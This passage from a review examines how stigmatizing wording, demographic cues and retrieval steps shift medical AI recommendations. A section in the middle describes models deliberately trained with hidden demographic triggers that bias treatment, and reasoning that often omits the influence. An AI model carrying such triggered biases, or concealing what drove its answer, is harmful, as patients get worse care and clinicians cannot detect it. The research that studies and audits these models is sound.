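| Maligning | has 8 to 10 pain crises a year that typically require opioids | "is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" |

Each condition had 15 versions of the note, ranging from a neutral one to one with all 21 changes. Each version came in 128 forms that varied the patient's name, age, gender and race. For sickle cell disease, where every patient was Black, the forms varied sexual orientation instead of race.

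The models chose one of four treatment options. The least intensive scored 0, the two intermediate options each scored 50 and the most intensive scored 100. For the sickle cell patient, 0 meant the non-opioid painkiller ketorolac and 100 meant 4 mg of the strong opioid hydromorphone. For the patient with obesity and knee pain, 0 meant no change to the current plan and 100 meant both an MRI scan and a referral to a surgeon.

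All nine models tended to choose less intensive treatment after reading stigmatizing notes. A single stigmatizing sentence lowered scores significantly, and more of them lowered scores further. Wording that expressed doubt had the largest effect on treatment. Fibromyalgia was the most affected condition and sickle cell disease the least. Huang and colleagues suggest that models have less to rely on besides the patient's word in fibromyalgia, because no laboratory test or scan confirms it. Decisions changed most in Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 and least in GLM-5.0.

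There was no control with 21 neutral rewordings. But if the models were sensitive to any change in wording, some would probably have shifted toward more treatment. The shifts were in a consistent direction, and more sentences had a larger effect, which suggests that the models responded to the stigma or to something that came with it.

The stigmatizing sentences contain some medical information. Vital signs and laboratory results are the same in both versions, as Huang and colleagues emphasize, but other facts differ. A patient who "frequently overuses" oxycodone takes excessive doses more often than one who "sometimes requires more". In the cirrhosis case, the patient has not drunk alcohol for 18 months according to the neutral note, while in the stigmatizing note he only "claims" this. A doctor deciding whether to refer him for a liver transplant would want to know if there was a reason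 for the doubt. The stigmatizing note also describes him as looking irritable, which can be a sign that liver failure is affecting his brain. Part of the change in treatment may therefore be a reasonable response to different facts.

A lower score does not always mean worse care, because the scale gives higher scores to more intensive treatment and to agreement with the patient's requests. For sickle cell disease, the strongest opioid dose gets the highest score. The experiment is good evidence that wording shifts decisions toward less treatment, but weaker evidence that the changed decisions are wrong.

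### Attitude scores and demographic effects

Huang and colleagues also gave the models PASS, a ten-item questionnaire designed to measure clinicians' attitudes toward patients. Respondents rate how much they like and respect the patient, and how likely the patient is to exaggerate discomfort, ignore medical advice, abuse drugs or manipulate staff. Attitude scores fell in every model and every condition. Blame lowered them most, and the largest drop was for sickle cell disease, the condition whose treatment scores had changed least.

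Huang and colleagues infer that stigmatizing language damages the model's underlying representation of a patient even when the treatment stays the same, but a questionnaire cannot establish that. Some items cover things that the note has just described. If a patient is described as "poorly compliant" with a drug, a higher estimate of the chance that he will ignore medical advice is a fair reading of the note, whatever the model's internal state. This objection applies less to the items on liking and respect, but those answers are still text that the model produces on request. The effect on treatment is better evidence of potential harm.

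Huang and colleagues calculated how strongly wording and demographics were each associated with the results. For treatment they used Cramér's V, which is 0 when two categories are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other. For attitudes they used η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in scores that a factor explains. By both measures, stigmatizing language had a far larger effect than the patient's name, age, gender, race or sexual orientation. They conclude that the main source of unequal treatment by AI is moving from open demographic prejudice to subtler forms such as stigmatizing language.

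The small demographic effects are consistent with the null results of Young and Matthews' pain audit, but the comparison between wording and demographics is uneven. The stigmatizing notes contain up to 21 changes that bear directly on whether to trust the patient, while a change of race alters a word or two, and a stronger manipulation usually produces a larger effect. The study also covers only four invented patients, because the 128 versions of each note are near-copies of a single case. The relative effects of wording and demographics could differ for other patients.

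The effect of stigmatizing language in a real hospital also depends on how often it appears. Almost every note gives the patient's age and sex, but only some contain such language. Like stray spacing in patients' messages, it creates a gap between groups only if it is more common for some groups than for others.

There is evidence that wording that questions a patient's credibility is more common in the records of some racial groups than others, including a 2025 study of electronic health records by Beach and colleagues, *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, which Huang and colleagues cite. This type of wording lowered treatment scores most, so a model could recommend less care for one group even if it ignored race completely.

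A test that changes only "Black" to "White" in a note would miss this gap, because the rest of the wording stays the same. Wording can also differ by disease. Most people with sickle cell disease in the United States are Black, so suspicion of patients who ask for opioids during a pain crisis falls mainly on Black patients, even if a clinician writes the same way about everyone who has the disease.

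## How models infer identity and use it

An identity cue could change a recommendation in at least two ways. The model may infer the patient's demographic group and treat that group differently, or the words that carry the cue may affect the answer without any inference about identity. Comparing answers cannot distinguish between these, so some researchers examine the computation inside the model.

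A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers called activations. To test whether the activations contain information such as the patient's gender, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read it from them. To test whether changing that information affects the answer, they use activation patching, which replaces some of the activations with those from another text. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so the evidence comes mostly from open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading chatbots.

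### What probes can read

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B. The probes were highly accurate, but Kearney and colleagues point out that the conversations were synthetic, written by a model instructed to express the user's identity.

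Real conversations reveal much less about a user's identity. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B to identify users' groups from real chats. When choosing between two equally common groups, the best probes scored about 70 out of 100, against about 50 for guessing. They also asked a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess each user's identity from a chat. It did better than always naming the most common group only for gender (58.6 against 49.8) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9). For ethnicity it scored 68.4, while always naming the most common group scored 73.2. Inferred identity is therefore unlikely to explain most of the differences in advice that result from earlier conversations.

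Even a high probe score can mean little if the text gives the answer away. A probe that detects hedging may only be picking up the word "maybe". Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best possible prediction from the full input:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

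Suppose a probe scores 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.8. The probe recovers 71% of what the model could have added to the simple features if the floor is 0.1, but only 20% if the floor is 0.55. Garg rechecked four well-known probing claims, including the claim that models represent their users' demographics, and found that the input text largely explains some of them.

### Why readable information may go unused

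A model can carry information that has no effect on its answer. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, studied requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request in a style that linguists associate with women (more hedges, tag questions and "we") or with men, and added an instruction to sign off with a man's or a woman's name. Probes on Llama-3.2-3B identified the gender of the name with 72% accuracy and the style with 99% accuracy. Requests in the style associated with women got simpler, less formal replies, but the name had no significant effect on the text GPT-4 wrote. The probe results and the name results come from different models, so the comparison between them is imperfect.

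In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) asked three models to name a patient's race from sentences in real hospital notes that hint at it through language or country, such as "Pt required a Spanish interpreter". Llama-3.1-8B labeled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Neurons (single units within a layer) associated with Asian countries and languages were more active than those associated with the word "Asian" itself, but they had less influence on the answers, which changed more when the neurons associated with the word were reversed.

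That intervention corrected about 80% of Llama's errors, but the test was limited. The model had only three races to choose from, so suppressing the wrong one left two, and its task was to name a race, not to recommend care. Hu and colleagues found that stated and implied cues involve only partly overlapping neurons, which may help explain why tests that use different cues lead to different conclusions about bias.

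### Changing gender or race inside the model

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used patching on medical tasks with OLMo-7B-Instruct. When asked to describe typical patients, the model described women in 98% of sarcoidosis cases and 94% of multiple sclerosis cases. In the US, women make up about 64% of sarcoidosis patients and 76% of multiple sclerosis patients.

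They located the model's representation of gender in three steps:

1. They ran the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the activations for "Male" at each layer.
2. They ran the request for a patient description and replaced the activations of one token at one layer with the saved ones.
3. They measured how much the probability of "Male" rose, as a share of the largest possible rise: (p after − p before) ÷ (1 − p before).

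The effect was strongest at layer 18, in the middle of the model, on the last part of the disease's name. Patching there at normal strength did not change the patient's gender, but when the researchers doubled the saved activations, the model described a man every time. Activations from the word "prostate" in a request about prostate cancer also worked, and they switched the gender in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers. The model therefore seems to use much the same representation of gender in medicine and elsewhere.

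Race was spread across more layers than gender. Patching an early layer (4) or the middle layers (18 to 20) affected it, but no single layer controlled race as reliably as layer 18 controlled gender. Patching several neighboring layers together worked better than patching one.

Ahsan and colleagues then tested a clinical judgment, whether a patient was at risk of depression. They used 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety and replaced the gendered words for the gender test. The table compares, in percentage points, the effect of patching with the effect of stating the patient's group in the prompt.

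| Difference in "at risk" answers | Patched | Stated |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 3.5 (± 2.2) | 3.6 |
| Black minus White patients | 8.25 (± 5.8) | 4.3 |

The wording of the summaries stayed the same across the patched comparisons, so it cannot explain these differences. The guessed-gender comparison in *The Medium is the Message* lacked this control. The result is direct evidence that a model's representation of the patient can change a clinical judgment.

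It is less certain how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers doubled the patched activations, which may create a state that no real note would produce. Patching gender had close to the same effect as stating it, which is reassuring. But patching had about twice the effect of the stated cue for race, so it may exaggerate that effect, although the margin of error is wide.

Patching also changed the correct diagnosis's average rank by 0.24 places between men and women, and by 0.08 places between Black and White patients. Both differences were statistically significant, but each comes from a single case that the model answered 500 times, so they could be absent or reversed in other cases.

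### Sparse autoencoders and race

Activations are hard to interpret because each number usually contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept.

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features to two models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B, as they processed hospital discharge summaries. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. Its value was higher for a random Black patient than for a random White patient 63% of the time in the 2B model and 72% in the 9B model.

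The researchers then increased this feature while the models judged whether 500 patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively.

Ahsan and Wallace describe the experiment as changing only the patient's race, but a feature that responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration may also add associations with violence to the model's representation of the patient. The experiment shows that the models associate Black patients with violence, but not how much race alone would raise the predicted risk.

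Stating the patient's race in the case is a cleaner test, and it had much smaller effects. The largest was in the 9B model's judgments about uterine fibroids, where replacing "white" with "African-American" raised the log odds of "yes" by 0.51, enough to raise a 50% chance to 62%. On whether to give pain medication, the smaller model favored Black patients by 0.17 and the larger one favored White patients by 0.20, so even two models from the same family can have opposite biases.

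Setting a feature to zero tests whether the model depends on it. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, zeroing the feature lowered the share who were Black from 88% to 46%. For the more realistic judgments, the researchers zeroed all the race-related features they had found, seven in one model and nine in the other. The racial gap did not change in three of five tests and narrowed by at most 0.05 in the other two. Race must therefore affect these judgments mostly through activations that the features do not capture.

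### Models with a planted bias

When a bias comes from ordinary training, nobody knows its exact cause, so there is no answer key for checking a method that claims to find it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, created one by training versions of Llama-3.1-8B with a known bias. Each version had one of three:

- diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman
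- choosing aggressive treatment when the patient is 19, 23 or 28
- choosing a low dose or mild medication when the patient is Asian

For each bias, GPT-5.2 wrote 1,500 training questions with the trigger (such as an Asian patient) and 500 without it. Training rewarded the biased option when the trigger was present and the correct option otherwise. The biased option was also correct in about half of the trigger questions, which kept the model from losing too much medical accuracy. In the rest it was wrong, so the model could not earn every reward by ignoring the trigger and answering correctly. Training covered only the choice of answer, so any tendency to write out reasoning predates it.

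For age and race, Wang and colleagues kept a trained version only if it chose the biased option at least 60% of the time with the trigger and at most 30% of the time without it. For gender, the limits were 75% and 5%. Of 603 trained versions, 163 passed.

Another model, Gemma 4 31B, then acted as an auditor. It was told that the audited model might be biased, but not how. It received ten of that model's answers, could write its own test cases, and in some audits could also use tools that read or alter activations. A judge scored how well its conclusion matched the planted bias, on a scale from 1 to 5.

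The auditor found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three internal tools helped with race, but one that pushes the model's activations toward honesty worsened the results for age. In one age audit with that tool, the altered model invented a lithium prescription, and the auditor pursued a supposed preference for lithium without testing the effect of the patient's age.

Planted biases are much stronger than most biases in ordinary models, and they may be stored differently because they come from brief training on one narrow habit. So a tool that finds them could still miss a natural bias. Failure to find a planted bias is more informative, because a tool that misses a strong bias will probably miss a weaker one too.

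### Whether written reasoning reveals the influence

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but a doctor who reads it may not see that the patient's identity influenced the answer. In the models with planted biases, the reasoning behind biased answers explicitly used the patient's race in 79% of cases, gender in 44% and age in 9%.

The figure for age is somewhat too low because the original model already chose the aggressive option about 30% of the time. But even if half of the "biased" answers were unrelated to the planted bias, and none of those mentioned age, the figure for the rest would be only 18%. Race may appear more often because it can sound medically relevant. In one case, the model's explanation for a low dose was that genetic differences might affect the patient's metabolism.

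When Ahsan and Wallace increased the feature for Black patients in their belligerence test, none of the reasoning mentioned race. This is weaker evidence of concealment than it appears, because increasing the feature may have changed more than race.

*MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4.1's reasoning changes when only the patient's pronouns change. The researchers used 2,000 medical questions in which physicians had marked the decisive symptoms. Each question had three versions, with the original pronouns, swapped pronouns or "they". Further copies left out one symptom at a time, bringing the total to about 69,000 items. The researchers converted the model's explanations into embeddings and measured their similarity, with 1 as the closest match. Average similarity was 0.84 to 0.86 for each pair of pronoun versions, and the lowest 5% of explanation pairs scored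 below about 0.73 to 0.75.

Ghosh and colleagues read 200 pairs near that lower limit for each comparison. Some explanations emphasized different symptoms, ordered the possible diagnoses or next steps differently, or added or dropped a test. Others differed only in tone. The researchers conclude that assumptions about gender appear to influence the reasoning even when the diagnosis stays the same.

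The data do not establish this, because the study has no resampling baseline and some pairs will always make up the lowest 5%. The study also used a language model to rewrite the questions for the gender swap, and the model may have changed more than the pronouns.

Similarity between explanations also cannot show whether they reflect what affected the model's answers. A model could write the same explanation for a man and a woman even if gender had affected its answer, and the pair would score as perfectly stable on this test. Comparing answers across counterfactual pairs is therefore a better test for bias than reading the reasoning.

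### Rival explanations

A recommendation may change because the model has learned from its training text to associate a group with a disease or behavior, and applies that association to an individual patient. The depression experiment supports this explanation because it changed the patched identity without changing the text.

Such associations need not match the medical records a model learned from. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examines an older model trained on hospital notes, using 98 sentence templates and eight combinations of race and gender. Of the model's significant associations, 65.6% contradicted the patterns in the notes, rising to 80% for Black patients. The audit attributes this to the model amplifying bias internally, but amplification would exaggerate the patterns in the notes, not contradict them.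 Some of the associations may come from the other text ClinicalBERT learned from before the hospital notes.

Another possibility is that models are sensitive to wording in general. Yang and colleagues' paraphrase control supports this explanation for most of the gender and style effects they measured. Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may treat writing style as a proxy for gender, but they found no effect from a woman's name, which points toward wording. If inferred gender had shaped the replies, the name should have affected them too.

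A model may also do worse on text unlike its training data, such as dialect, typos or a patient's rambling account. If unfamiliarity is the cause, equally unusual text with no social meaning should reduce performance as much, and a more familiar style should restore it. The evidence is mixed. Hofmann and colleagues found that random noise could not account for the models' prejudice against African American English, but Singh and colleagues found that returning the text to the exam's style recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

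Patching could help show whether a model responds to an implied cue because it infers the patient's identity or because of the wording itself. A researcher could give the model a patient's message in dialect and replace only the activations that represent the patient's identity. If the recommendation then matched the one for standard English, inferred identity would be the likely cause. If the recommendation didn't change, the wording or its unfamiliarity would be more likely. The patching studies of medical judgments have so far changed gender and race, but not in messages where the cue comes from dialect, tone or storytelling.

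## How patient cues act at each step of a retrieval system

Suppose a patient asks a medical RAG system, "I'm Black and my creatinine is high. How bad is my kidney function?" (Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly.) The word "Black" may change which documents the search returns, and some of those documents may give different advice for Black patients. The model may also interpret the same documents differently when the question mentions race.

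### An identity word in a keyword search

BM25 gives each document a score by adding up a contribution from every word it shares with the question:

score = Σ IDF(t) × f(k + 1) ÷ [f + k(1 − b + bL)]

Here t is a word in the question, f is how often it occurs in the document, and L is the document's length divided by the average length. The constants k and b, often 1.2 and 0.75, keep long or repetitive documents from dominating. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is roughly the natural logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain t, so rare words count most.

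When a word occurs once in a document of average length, the fraction equals 1 and the word adds exactly its IDF to the score. If "kidney" occurs in 5% of documents, "creatinine" in 2% and "Black" in 1%, their weights are about 3.0, 3.9 and 4.6. A paper on interpreting high creatinine contains the first two words and scores 6.9. A survey of attitudes to kidney donation among Black adults contains "kidney" and "Black". It scores 3.0 if the man leaves out his race but 7.6 if he includes it, which ranks it above the creatinine paper even though it cannot help him.

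BM25 matches words by spelling rather than meaning, so patient cues affect its results erratically. "Black" matches "black stools", a sign of internal bleeding, but not "African American". A patient's surname can also affect the results, since "Washington" matches studies carried out in Washington State. If a patient misspells "creatinine" as "creatnine", the question loses its most useful match, because properly edited papers don't contain the misspelling.

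### An identity word in an embedding

A retriever that compares embeddings can match "Black" with "African American" but can still rank the wrong paper higher. In a simplified example, each embedding has two numbers, one for clinical content and one for demographic content. The retriever scores a document by multiplying each of its numbers by the corresponding number in the query's embedding and adding the results.

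| | Document A (0.80, 0) | Document B (0.65, 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain query (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Query with identity (0.90, 0.436) | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Document A is the more relevant paper and ranks first when the query is purely clinical. Document B is less relevant but concerns the patient's demographic group. When the query also includes the patient's identity, B scores 0.90 × 0.65 + 0.436 × 0.50, or about 0.80, and ranks above A.

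B gains from the demographic match, while A loses because the query's clinical number falls from 1 to 0.90. That number falls because many systems scale every query vector to the same length, so a larger demographic number means a smaller clinical one.

B ranks above A when the query's demographic number exceeds 30% of its clinical number. If B's clinical number were 0.78 instead of 0.65, 4% would be enough. Documents that are almost equally relevant therefore swap places most easily, and those swaps do the least harm. Counting the changed documents doesn't show how harmful the changes are, so auditors also need to judge whether the new documents are worse.

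Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, none labeled "clinical" or "demographic". *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) used activation patching to trace how gendered words affect the scores of five small retrievers. It used 118 general web searches in which gender should not matter, with male, female and neutral versions of each matching document. The gender signal was present where the words entered the network and reached the final embedding mainly through a few attention heads (components that pass information between words) in the last layers.

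The same heads also carried information about whether a document's words matched the search. Real retrievers therefore separate the two kinds of content less neatly than the example does, and trying to remove gender could make the search less accurate. Chen and colleagues changed only the documents, but a similar network encodes the query, so gendered words in a patient's question are probably processed in a similar way.

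Patient cues probably shift the embedding of a short question more than that of a long one. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) includes a test of 36,562 conclusions from chest X-ray reports, each with and without a description of the patient's age, sex and race. Adding the description moved the embeddings of the shortest quarter of the texts 2.8 times as far as those of the longest quarter. According to the fitted curve, doubling a text's length reduces the movement by about 37%. The encoder came from an image generator, so these figures may not hold for a medical retriever.

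*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) reports similar results for job searches. Longer queries generally made rankings more stable when gendered wording changed, though their effect on which gender benefited varied by model. Larger retrievers were not reliably less sensitive to the wording. If medical retrievers behave similarly, tests that use paragraph-long exam cases will underestimate how much such wording affects results for a patient who types one line.

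### Retrieval shift in medical systems

*Retrieval Shift as a Source of Demographic Bias in Medical RAG* (ICML 2026) addresses this problem most directly. It uses medical licensing questions from the MedQA dataset, with the patient's demographic details changed. Rawat, Moon and colleagues (2024) had already altered MedQA in this way in *DiversityMedQA*, where they changed gender and ethnicity and filtered the results so that the clinical outcome stayed the same.

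The retrieval-shift study reports that three medical RAG systems were substantially more sensitive to the demographic changes than two stand-alone models. The changes also altered the retrieved evidence considerably. Papers that matched the patient's group but had no clinical relevance often replaced relevant ones, as document B replaced document A in the example.

The study's abstract gives no figures, so it supports a claim about the direction of these effects but not their size. The comparison isolates the effect of retrieval only if the same language models wrote the answers with and without documents, which the abstract does not specify. Greater sensitivity to patient cues also does not mean that one group gets worse advice.

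The shift persisted in collections without a strong demographic imbalance, and the researchers conclude that its root cause is the way retrievers represent text. The two-axis example shows why even a collection with equal numbers of papers about every group would not prevent the shift. A question from a Black patient would still move toward papers about Black patients, and one from an Asian patient toward papers about Asian patients. But the keyword example produces the same shift without any learned representation. A more general explanation is that both methods rank papers by their similarity to the question, and a paper about the same kind of patient really is similar to it.

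A classifier that filtered the retrieved papers helped only partially. Such a filter can only remove papers, so it cannot recover relevant ones that the search missed.

### Testing the retriever on its own

Retrievers also respond to implied cues. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested BM25 and five embedding-based retrievers on African American Language. For each patient's question, the retriever had to find the doctor's original reply in a collection of 112,165 doctors' replies from an online health service.

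Tang and colleagues used two sets of questions. For the first, they took 4,999 questions in mainstream English and automatically added features of African American Language, making three versions of each. The second had 647 real questions that a classifier had identified as African American Language and a similar number in mainstream English. On both sets, all six retrievers ranked the correct reply lower for questions in African American Language than for those in mainstream English.

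Each set has a weakness that the other lacks. The automatic rewriting can produce clumsy questions, such as "how might can that renal functions be monitored", wording that few people would use in any dialect. The real questions avoid this problem but come from different patients with different complaints, so one group's questions may have been harder to match. The classifier may also have picked out informal typing in general, since one of its examples contains "u" for "you" and the typo "ahe". Because the two sets agree, it is less likely that either weakness explains the whole result.

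Differences in vocabulary do not seem to explain the gap on the rewritten questions either, since most of it remained after statistically adjusting for how many words each version shared with the documents. Probes could also detect dialect in the embeddings beyond what the individual words revealed, although, as with language models, detectable information does not always affect the output. Testing equally unusual misspellings that have no link to any group would help show how much of the gap is specific to dialect.

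Mean reciprocal rank, the score that Tang and colleagues used, does not directly measure harm. It gives a question 1 point if the correct reply comes first, 1/2 if second, and 1/10 if tenth. A fall from first to third lowers the score by 0.67 points, but a system that passes 15 documents to its model would still include the reply. A fall from tenth to twentieth lowers the score by only 0.05 points, but the model would no longer receive the reply. Another doctor's reply to a similar question might also be just as useful as the original.

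In *Metamorphic Fairness Testing of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Oliveira, Vergilio and colleagues (2026) measured how many retrieved passages stay the same when a question includes an identity term. They took 99 general questions from Reddit, added each of 21 terms such as "Hispanic" or "elderly", and retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each version. Retrieval overlap is the number of passages retrieved for both versions divided by the number retrieved for at least one. If m of the five passages are the same, the overlap is m ÷ (10 − m).

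| Added term | Average overlap | Approximate number of five passages kept |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.55 | 3.5 |
| Gender | 0.40 | 2.8 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.28 | 2.2 |
| Race | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| All 21 terms | 0.33 | 2.5 |

Some of the new passages changed the answer. When the question was what people waste money on, one model answered Amway, a direct-selling company. When the question included "Hispanic", the retriever returned passages about Hispanic identity, and the model answered that people waste money on promoting a term for Hispanic people. When "non-binary" was added to a question about what everyone loves, the retriever returned a passage on theology, and another model answered "God".

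These questions are short and vague, so hundreds of passages may match them about equally well, and a small change to the query can replace several of the passages retrieved. The retrieved documents would probably change less for a specific medical question. The study also used only one retriever.

A low overlap may be due to the change in wording rather than to identity. Repeating the identical question usually returns the same documents, so a resampling baseline at this step would show almost no change, and any difference would look like an effect of identity. A neutral rewording is a more useful baseline. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) found that retrieval reduced errors overall but introduced new inconsistency, because the search was sensitive to the prompt's wording. If neutral rewording gave an overlap of 0.45 in Oliveira and colleagues' test, for example,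 identity would account for only 0.12 of the drop to 0.33.

Oliveira and colleagues also tested a retriever on a collection of online comments labeled as toxic or not. They checked whether an identity term in the query changed the number of toxic comments among the four returned. The number changed for 42% of queries with "gay" and 25% of those with "straight", which serves as a partial control. Much of the change with "gay" might therefore occur with any term for sexual orientation. The 17-point difference may reflect the collection as much as the retriever, because a search of online comments for "gay" is likely to find insults.

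### What the documents contain

Even a perfectly stable retriever can supply biased material, for example when its documents cover some patient groups less than others. This is a particular concern when a system looks for similar past patients instead of research papers. The hospital database MIMIC-III, which many researchers use to build and test such systems, covers 46,520 intensive-care patients treated in Boston between 2001 and 2012. According to *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (2022), 70% of them are White, 8% Black and 4% Asian.

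If a system retrieves five of these patients without regard to race, there is about a 66% chance (0.92⁵) that none are Black and about an 82% chance that none are Asian. Their absence can cause errors only when a disease looks different in different patients, as with a rash that is red on pale skin and hard to see on dark skin.

*Stochastic Retrieval for Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2026) tested a clinical RAG system on MIMIC-III and found that making search results more varied reduced demographic bias but lowered accuracy. That trade-off makes sense if the most similar past patients are usually the most informative, whatever their race.

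Retrieval shift can also be helpful. If the patient with the rash mentions having dark skin, the search should move toward papers on dark skin. The shift is a fault only when the patient's group is irrelevant to the question or the matching papers concern a different illness.

Documents can also contain outdated race-based guidance, which the man with high creatinine is at risk of receiving. A widely used formula from 2009 multiplied the estimated kidney function of Black patients by 1.159. This could delay care, because patients in the United States can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimate falls to 20. If the formula gave a Black man 18 without the multiplier, it gave him 20.9 with it, so his waiting time would not have started until his kidneys got worse. In 2021 a task force of two US kidney organizations recommended a formula that leaves out race.

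A textbook or paper from before 2021 may present the multiplier as correct. A RAG system that retrieves such a document could repeat its advice accurately and cite a respectable source. Checks for made-up statements would not catch the error, because the statement matches the document. Retrieval from a current collection can correct the race-based errors that Omiye and colleagues found in stand-alone models, but retrieval from an outdated one can reintroduce them in a newer model.

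The patient's wording may make outdated material easier to find. A question containing "Black" and "kidney function" closely matches a paper that explains how to adjust kidney function estimates for Black patients. Guidance that gives the newer formula may not mention race, so the word "Black" wouldn't raise its ranking. Papers that argue against the adjustment also discuss race, so they would rank higher too. Which kind comes first depends on the collection, and a system that favors recent documents is more likely to return the right one.

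Biased documents can influence even a model that shows little bias on its own. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation* (2026) tested this in English, Japanese and Chinese, using document collections with controlled amounts of stereotyped content about gender, race, age and religion. The generated answers often amplified the bias in the documents. The test questions were designed to reveal social stereotypes rather than elicit medical advice, so the result shows that documents can bias answers but not how often medical documents do so.

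### How the model reads the documents

The model may rely heavily on a retrieved document or ignore it, so a change in the documents does not always change the answer. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), a large evaluation by medical experts, found that RAG systems sometimes retrieved irrelevant passages or failed to use relevant ones, and that retrieval could make answers less accurate and less complete.

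Oliveira and colleagues' data make it possible to check whether a change in the retrieved documents leads to a changed answer. In the part of their study that used online comments, three small models judged whether a short text was positive, negative or neutral. The researchers recorded whether an identity term changed the number of toxic comments retrieved and whether it changed the model's judgment. The table, calculated from their counts, compares how often the judgment changed when that number changed and when it did not.

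| Model | Number of toxic comments changed (612 cases) | Number stayed the same (1,488 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.0% | 31.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1% | 16.3% |
| Nemotron-8B | 22.5% | 37.3% |

If the retriever were the main source of the changed judgments, these judgments should be more common in the first column. That is true only for Mistral. Oliveira and colleagues describe Llama as passing the retriever's bias through to its answers, because the overall rates of change were similar (30% for the answers and 29% for the retriever). But the two kinds of change mostly occurred in different cases, so the similar rates are not evidence that one caused the other.

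The number of toxic comments is a crude measure, since all four comments can change while that number stays the same. Online comments also have little bearing on whether a product review is positive, whereas retrieved text is more relevant when a model needs a drug dose from a guideline. These results are still a reason to test the whole system, because answers may stay the same after a large shift in retrieval and may change even when retrieval is stable.

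A researcher can isolate how identity affects a model's reading of retrieved passages by leaving identity out of the search but keeping it in the model's prompt. *Beyond Binary Audits* (Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard, 2026) used this design to study decisions about opioids after surgery. The study combined each of ten vignettes with 20 sets of risk factors, such as opioid tolerance, to produce 200 cases. Each case had eight versions that differed in the patient's race and gender. The system searched 77 sources of guidance on pain and surgery without using the patient's name or demographics, so all eight versions of a case came with the same ten passages.

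The models could prescribe one, two or four weeks of medication or choose none of these. GPT-5.4 chose the same option for all eight versions in 92.5% of cases, GPT-4.1-mini in 92%, Llama 3.1 8B in 90.5% and GPT-4o-mini in 69%. Treatment therefore sometimes differed even when the documents were identical, although no group received significantly more or less medication overall. Roy and colleagues ran each prompt once, so some of the disagreement may be random. Three of the models were more consistent with guidelines than without them, while GPT-4o-mini was less consistent.

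The order of the passages can also matter. Roy and colleagues gave the models the same passages in random and in reverse order for 80 prompts, eight versions of each of the ten original vignettes. An opioid prescription was appropriate in all 80. GPT-5.4 prescribed an opioid in 79 with the random order and 69 with the reverse order, while the other three models changed little. Because there were only ten vignettes, one or two unusual cases could account for most of GPT-5.4's difference.

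If this sensitivity is real, an identity cue could change the answer without changing which documents the system retrieves. In the two-axis example, a system that passes on both documents would return the same two with and without identity in the query, an overlap of 1, but in reversed order. An audit should therefore compare document order as well as overlap.

### Opposite questions about the same evidence

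Patients often reveal what they hope or fear when they ask about a treatment. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such phrasing affects how models read medical evidence. The experiment varied the wording of questions but not the patient's identity, so it measures sensitivity to wording at the reading step and does not directly show demographic bias.

Yun and colleagues took treatments and conditions from 368 systematic reviews and gave eight models the abstracts of the trials in each review. Experts had already selected these trials, so the study had no search step. For each review, the researchers wrote pairs of questions with opposite framings, such as "Is X safe for Y?" and "Is X dangerous for Y?" Other pairs mentioned what a friend, a doctor or an AI had said about the treatment. The full set had 6,614 pairs.

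Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the conclusion of each answer: the treatment made the outcome higher, lower or no different, or the evidence was uncertain. Yun and colleagues asked the positive question twice as a baseline.

| Questions | Agreement, same question twice | Agreement, opposite framings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technical questions | 76.2% | 72.0% | 4.2 points |
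| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 points |
| Conversations of several turns | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 points |

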